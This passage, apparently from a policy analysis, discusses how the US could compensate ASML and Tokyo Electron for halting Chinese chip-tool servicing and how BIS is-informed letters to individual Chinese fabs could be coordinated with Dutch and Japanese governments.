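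Under both versions of the act, officials would assess incentives for allies, but neither version provides any money. Compensation would be affordable. If ASML earned a gross margin of 50% on €1.6 billion of annual Chinese servicing, replacing the lost profit would cost about €800 million a year, or €4 billion over the act's five years. That is about 10% of the $39 billion in manufacturing grants that Congress provided for American chip factories in 2022. Tokyo Electron would expect similar compensation. Congress may not want to pay profitable foreign companies to stop working in China, and money would not resolve Jetten's objection about who decides Dutch policy. Compensation could take other forms, such as American orders for ASML machines or lower tariffs on Dutch goods, which would be easier to present as part of a trade agreement.

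BIS can also target individual factories with is-informed letters, as it did in April 2026 with Hua Hong, the foundry reportedly set to take over some of SMIC's work for Huawei. The letters give a factory little time to stockpile, and they let BIS act while a new production line is still starting up, as Fujian Jinhua's was in 2018. BIS can also use them without restricting factories that make car chips.

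But a letter binds only the company that receives it. If BIS writes only to Applied, Lam and KLA, Tokyo Electron can take over many of their orders, and ASML can keep servicing the factory's scanners. This would add to the complaint about unequal treatment that led to the MATCH Act. A Chinese company can also move machines or parts to a factory that no letter mentions.

Letters would work better if allied governments sent their own on the same day. The three governments would have to agree only on one factory and the evidence that it makes advanced chips, which is much easier than matching the whole American system. The Dutch government could refuse ASML licences to supply parts and software to that site. Japan would need a legal basis to stop Tokyo Electron's engineers from servicing it. The governments would have to keep the plan secret until all the letters were sent.
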